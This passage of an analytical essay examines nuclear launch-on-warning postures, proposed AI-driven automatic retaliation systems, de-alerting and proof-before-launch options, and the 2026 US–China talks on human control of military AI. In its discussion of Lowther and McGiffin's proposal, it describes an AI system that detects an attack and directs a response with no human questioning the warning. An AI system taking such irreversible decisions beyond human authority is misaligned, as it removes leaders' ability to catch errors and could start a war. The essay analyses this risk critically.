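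This is the best argument for automatic retaliation, and it applies only to a system that waits for nuclear explosions. A false alarm from a satellite can't trigger Perimeter by itself. But if a limited nuclear strike or an accidental explosion coincided with a breakdown in communications while the system was active, the duty officers might start an all-out war that their surviving leaders were trying to prevent. The officers could refuse to launch, but in a sealed bunker they would have little independent information to base that decision on.

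In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, wrote that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI. They feared that faster and stealthier weapons could disable American command before the president had time to respond. The Clingendael Spectator says the proposed system would detect an incoming attack, decide on a response and direct it. It would therefore save time only by taking the decision away from the president. If it acted before impact, a warning error would lead directly to a launch, with nobody there to question the warning.

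A less drastic remedy is to ensure that a human order can still get through. In 1968, the US Strategic Air Command introduced a system that, once a person had activated it, could transmit launch messages even if the command centres were then destroyed. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if satellites failed. These measures automate the delivery of an order but leave the decision to people, so they help only if someone with authority survives to give the order.

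### Does an automatic threat deter?

An automatic system might also deter an attack by convincing the enemy that nobody can call off the retaliation. Schelling compared such commitments to a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel. Horowitz and colleagues object that automation is software, which is hard to show an opponent. A state could therefore lose control of its own forces without convincing anyone that it had.

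Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people react when they believe the threat. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

| Participants | Effect of automating the threat on its credibility | Effect on willingness to defy it |
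|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | 12 percentage points more likely to seem real | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, milder wording | Higher | No clear effect |
| 117 British MPs | No clear effect | 9 percentage points lower |

Automation gave the threat some advantage in every experiment, but the advantage was not always the same. In the first experiment, it also raised the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by about 13 percentage points. The MPs saw no clear difference in that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings do not mean states should adopt such systems.

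The study also provides little support for the kind of "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. It tested a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas their system would threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, which is already fairly credible without automation. An automatic system might attract an attack if an enemy thought it could disable the software. In wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

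### Who could slow things down?

Engineers can save some minutes and preserve them for leaders to decide. For example, they could let software alert officers and start assembling a conference sooner, but not let it move up the president's deadline for deciding. This would be worthwhile even if it saved only a minute or two.

Leaders could practise with false alarms, as crews do, and learn to ask which sensors have reported independently and what new evidence will arrive before the deadline. A president can't rehearse as often as a duty officer, but a few realistic exercises might be enough to teach those questions. Officials would also learn whether their briefings left the president any practical way to disagree.

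Neither remedy controls what the other side does. A government can program a pause into its system, but its rival may not know about the pause or trust it. In a crisis, the government will also be tempted to remove the pause if it expects to lose its missiles by waiting.

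## What would changing the launch posture do about the remaining failures?

A government that expects to lose its silo missiles can't safely wait out a doubtful alarm, and better software or training won't remove that expectation. Rautenbach therefore looked for a remedy outside the machine. His argument has three premises:

1. Engineers may be unable to remove some flaws of machine learning in the near term, and states have strong incentives to install it anyway.
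2. Launch on warning makes these flaws catastrophic, because leaders must act within minutes, under intense pressure and often on poor information.
3. A policy that makes a launch within minutes nearly impossible limits the damage, even if nobody repairs the machine.

The evidence on testing and on unfamiliar events supports his claim that some flaws will remain. His point about minutes is also right for false alarms of a missile attack, because once the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion, everyone knows there was no attack, as NORAD found in October 1962. Waiting exposes the error whether the cause was a faulty chip, a new type of rocket, two sensors with shared software or a crew that trusted its screen, but launch on warning requires a decision before the predicted time of impact.

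Whether the third premise holds depends on the policy. Rautenbach wrote in one passage that changing the launch posture could make inadvertent use "effectively impossible", and in another that the danger would fall drastically but remain. The second claim is more accurate, because some options prevent a quick launch less firmly than others, and none corrects mistakes that develop over days.

### Waiting for impact with the missiles still ready

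The simplest option is to drop launch on warning but keep the missiles ready to fire. Planners would remove the option to launch before impact from the war plans, crews would stop training for it, and officers would not offer it to the president during an alarm. The country could still retaliate within minutes of the first explosions.

Changing the launch posture would change the work of everyone earlier in the chain from warning to launch. Missing an attack would do less harm, so designers could set a higher alarm threshold. An officer could report "unknown" and keep checking.

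But this would change only the policy. The missiles could still launch within minutes, and a president could restore the old policy in a crisis, when a false alarm is most believable. The United States already says it doesn't depend on launching during an attack, though it keeps the ability to do so. Dropping the option would go further, but other governments would have trouble telling the difference.

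### Physical delays

De-alerting means changing the missiles or their equipment so that launching them would take hours or days. Crews could open a safety switch that someone has to close by hand at the silo, remove a component, or store the warheads somewhere else. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the US bomber force off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon announced similar steps.

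A physical delay protects against a leader's change of mind as well as a false alarm. If a frightened president ordered a launch, technicians would need longer to restore the missiles than the alarm could last. The delay also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch harder. But a state that de-alerted its silos and left its submarines ready could still launch the submarines' missiles by mistake.

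Changing the launch posture would help much less with a slow misjudgement. If false intelligence convinced a government over several days that an attack was coming, the government would have time to return its missiles to alert and then use them.

### Off alert most of the time

In 2006 Podvig proposed a compromise, which Rautenbach described as keeping forces "off alert most of the time" and returning them to alert when necessary. Rautenbach thought this would practically end the risk of a mistaken launch in peacetime. He also hoped it would signal that neither side wanted to strike first and give both a reason to talk.

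In Barrett and colleagues' model, estimates of the yearly risk were half to two-thirds lower when mistaken launches could happen only in a crisis, so keeping forces off alert in calm periods might reduce the risk by roughly that much.

Podvig's proposal would not reduce the risk during crises, and returning to alert would add a new source of tension just as a crisis began.

### Proof before launch

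A government could also require evidence beyond a sensor warning. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, proposed a version called "decide under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) recommended it for the United States. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to attack after a delay. Submarines and silo missiles might prepare while the bombers stayed on the ground to avoid alarming the adversary. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order.

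Falcone and colleagues use a fictional Space Force sergeant to illustrate the effect on crews. New software reports an incoming missile but no longer lets him see the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it. Under the new policy, he could report the warning, keep checking, and correct himself later.

They would accept either further sensor reports or confirmation of an impact as grounds for going ahead. These standards are very different, because further sensor reports may share a fault with the original warning, while a nuclear explosion is evidence from outside the missile-warning system. A strict rule would require evidence from outside that system. Around 1960, the United States was already installing the Bomb Alarm System, a separate network to report nuclear explosions.

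The delayed order's default also matters. Falcone and colleagues want the order to survive the president's death or a loss of communications, so the forces would attack unless someone cancelled it. If communications failed during a false alarm, nobody might be able to cancel it. They recognise that someone could create this danger deliberately, but expect other communication links to work if there has been no real attack. Making the order lapse unless someone confirmed an explosion would be safer, although a successor would then need the authority and the means to confirm it.

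| Option | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for impact, missiles ready | Planned launches on a false alarm | A return to the old policy in a crisis |
| Physical delays | Any quick launch of the missiles covered | Other missiles, a race to restore readiness |
| Off alert in calm periods | Most peacetime launches on a false alarm | False alarms in a crisis |
| Proof of an explosion | Launches caused by warning errors alone | A mistake about who caused the explosion, an order nobody can cancel |

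All four leave a government free to use nuclear weapons first. Even without a false alarm, a leader might do so because of a false intelligence report, a bad recommendation from a language model or a conventional war that was going badly.

### The case for keeping the option

Supporters of launch on warning argue that if an attacker knows the silo missiles won't be launched before impact, it can plan to destroy many of them in one strike. The victim would then have to rely on its bombers and submarines, and on communications that the same attack might have damaged. Harold Brown argued that launching before impact would deny the attacker that chance.

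Many American officials believed that the option to launch on warning prevented nuclear war by making a first strike unattractive. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter administration's Defense Department supported launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, and so did Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government. If they were right, removing the option to prevent an accident could make a deliberate attack more likely.

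De-alerting could also make a crisis more dangerous, even if it makes calm periods safer. Suppose that two states each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready, and that one starts six hours after the other, when it notices the other's preparations. The state that started first will be able to launch its silo missiles six hours before the second can. Its leaders may be tempted to use that advantage, and the other side's leaders know this, so both have a reason to start preparing at the first sign of trouble. Technicians returning to the silos would also look like preparations for an attack to analysts and to any software that searches for such signs.

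Verification is also hard because satellites can't show whether a switch inside a silo is open. Inspectors could check the switch, but technicians could close it again after the inspectors left. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the two countries have no treaty inspections to build on. Rautenbach also expected domestic political pressure to preserve the land-based missiles, and thought the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan made a change of doctrine very unlikely.

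### How much would a state lose by waiting?

The main reply is that a state can retaliate without its silos. Submarines at sea don't need to launch before the first impact, because an attacker can't destroy them unless it can find them. They reduce what a state loses by waiting, as guaranteed retaliation does, but without an automatic system. This benefit still depends on communication links that can carry an order to the submarines after an attack, so spending money on those links may improve safety more than spending it on faster warning software.

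Even the silos might survive better than the objection assumes. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty.

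These results depend on assumptions about the accuracy and number of the attacking warheads, and an attack by Russia and China together could be larger. The results are also about American forces, and a state with few submarines at sea, or with submarines an enemy could track, has a stronger reason to keep launch on warning.

Submarines also weaken the argument about a race to return to alert. A six-hour lead in preparing silo missiles is worth little if the other side can already retaliate from the sea. Leaders may still panic, so states would be wise to de-alert gradually. A policy of waiting for impact avoids the race because it leaves the missiles ready. Since a rival could not be sure that the state would wait, the policy would preserve some deterrence but do little to reassure the rival.

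Verification matters less for a unilateral change, because a country that stops planning to launch on warning removes one way it could start a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. It is still exposed to the rival's mistakes, and reducing those would require the rival to change too.

If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would do equal harm, dropping launch on warning is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by more than it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack. Nobody knows the size of either change. If both countries could remove nearly all of Barrett and colleagues' median risk of 0.9 per cent a year by dropping launch on warning, the option would have to prevent a deliberate attack about once every 110 years to be worth keeping. At the bottom of their range, 0.02 per cent, preventing one every 5,000 years would be enough.

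The case for waiting seems stronger for countries with secure submarines. The submarines alone could deliver a devastating retaliation, so the option to launch silo missiles on warning probably deters few attacks that the submarines would not. This is a judgement about how adversaries think, and the history of deterrence can't confirm it.

### Critics inside the government

People who worked on US nuclear policy made many of these arguments. Besides McNamara and Odom, Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, had doubts, according to the National Security Archive. When NATO's commander wanted missiles that could react within two to five minutes of a warning, Smith thought this contradicted the commander's emphasis on a force that could survive an attack, because such a force has less need to react instantly.

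Paul Nitze, a veteran official who strongly supported a large nuclear arsenal, warned that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Fred Iklé criticised the policy in the Washington Post before he joined the Reagan administration. Bruce Blair criticised it from experience, having practised it about a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974.

Their record shows that some insiders also worry about accidental launch. But other well-informed insiders supported the option to launch on warning, and no president has abandoned it. The two groups disagreed mostly about which danger was greater.

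### Can rules for AI do the same work?

A government could keep its launch posture and restrict what AI may do. A ban on AI throughout nuclear command looks unlikely. Rautenbach cites a study finding that machine learning could become part of 39 per cent of NC3 subsystems. In Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech given in July, Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command as calling AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was describing data analysis, which a rule about the launch decision would not restrict.

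The newest American and Chinese commitment is broad. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only a more general call to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent* pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would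 check compliance.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority will mean something only if security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also complained that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

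Some safeguards would be easy to write down, such as rules against letting software delete tracks or using AI-written intelligence to confirm an attack. A state could adopt these rules by itself, but other states would have great difficulty checking that it followed them, because inspectors would need access to some of its most secret software.

If an agreement guaranteed leaders ten minutes to examine the evidence before deciding, a state with the time budget described earlier could comply only by giving up launch on warning. That budget leaves at most five minutes, even with instant assessment. Safeguards that limit the software can reduce the number of errors that reach a leader, but giving leaders enough time to question an error requires a different posture.

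### Sharing warning data

States could also check their alarms against each other's sensors. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data from their warning systems, but it never opened. A smaller version had worked for a few weeks in Colorado, where Russian officers sat with Americans over the New Year in case computers mishandled the date change to 2000.

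Shared data would help most with events that neither side intended as an attack, such as the Norwegian research rocket or a missile test by another country. It would help much less if one partner suspected the other. A government that had launched an attack would deny it, so a denial would be weak evidence. Data sent automatically by the other side's sensors would be harder to fake, but the recipient would still wonder whether the other side had altered it.

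### The US–China incident channel

The newest proposal is a US-China communication channel for AI-related incidents. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and continue the dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the next round for November. The White House also promised a meeting by then, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

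The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next exchange. The two countries had agreed to create the channel but had published no rules on which incidents to report or how quickly.

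War on the Rocks (2026) compares these plans to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to improve communication between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. Such measures often cannot be enforced, and states can abandon them easily. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

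The US–China channel would probably be too slow to settle a missile alarm, because someone would have to notice a possible AI error, decide to disclose it and persuade the other side within a few minutes. The dialogue grew out of trade talks led by Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, so a warning officer would also need a military link. The two armed forces have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

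Over several days, however, a channel could let each side ask about the other's actions or explain its own, which a change of posture can't do. American officials could have used one to ask about the Chinese ship's cargo before sending anyone to board it. China could explain an unusual movement of missiles before an analyst's software reported it as preparation for war. Each side would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, but it would have time to look for other evidence.

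Russia is not part of the channel. At a meeting with Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).
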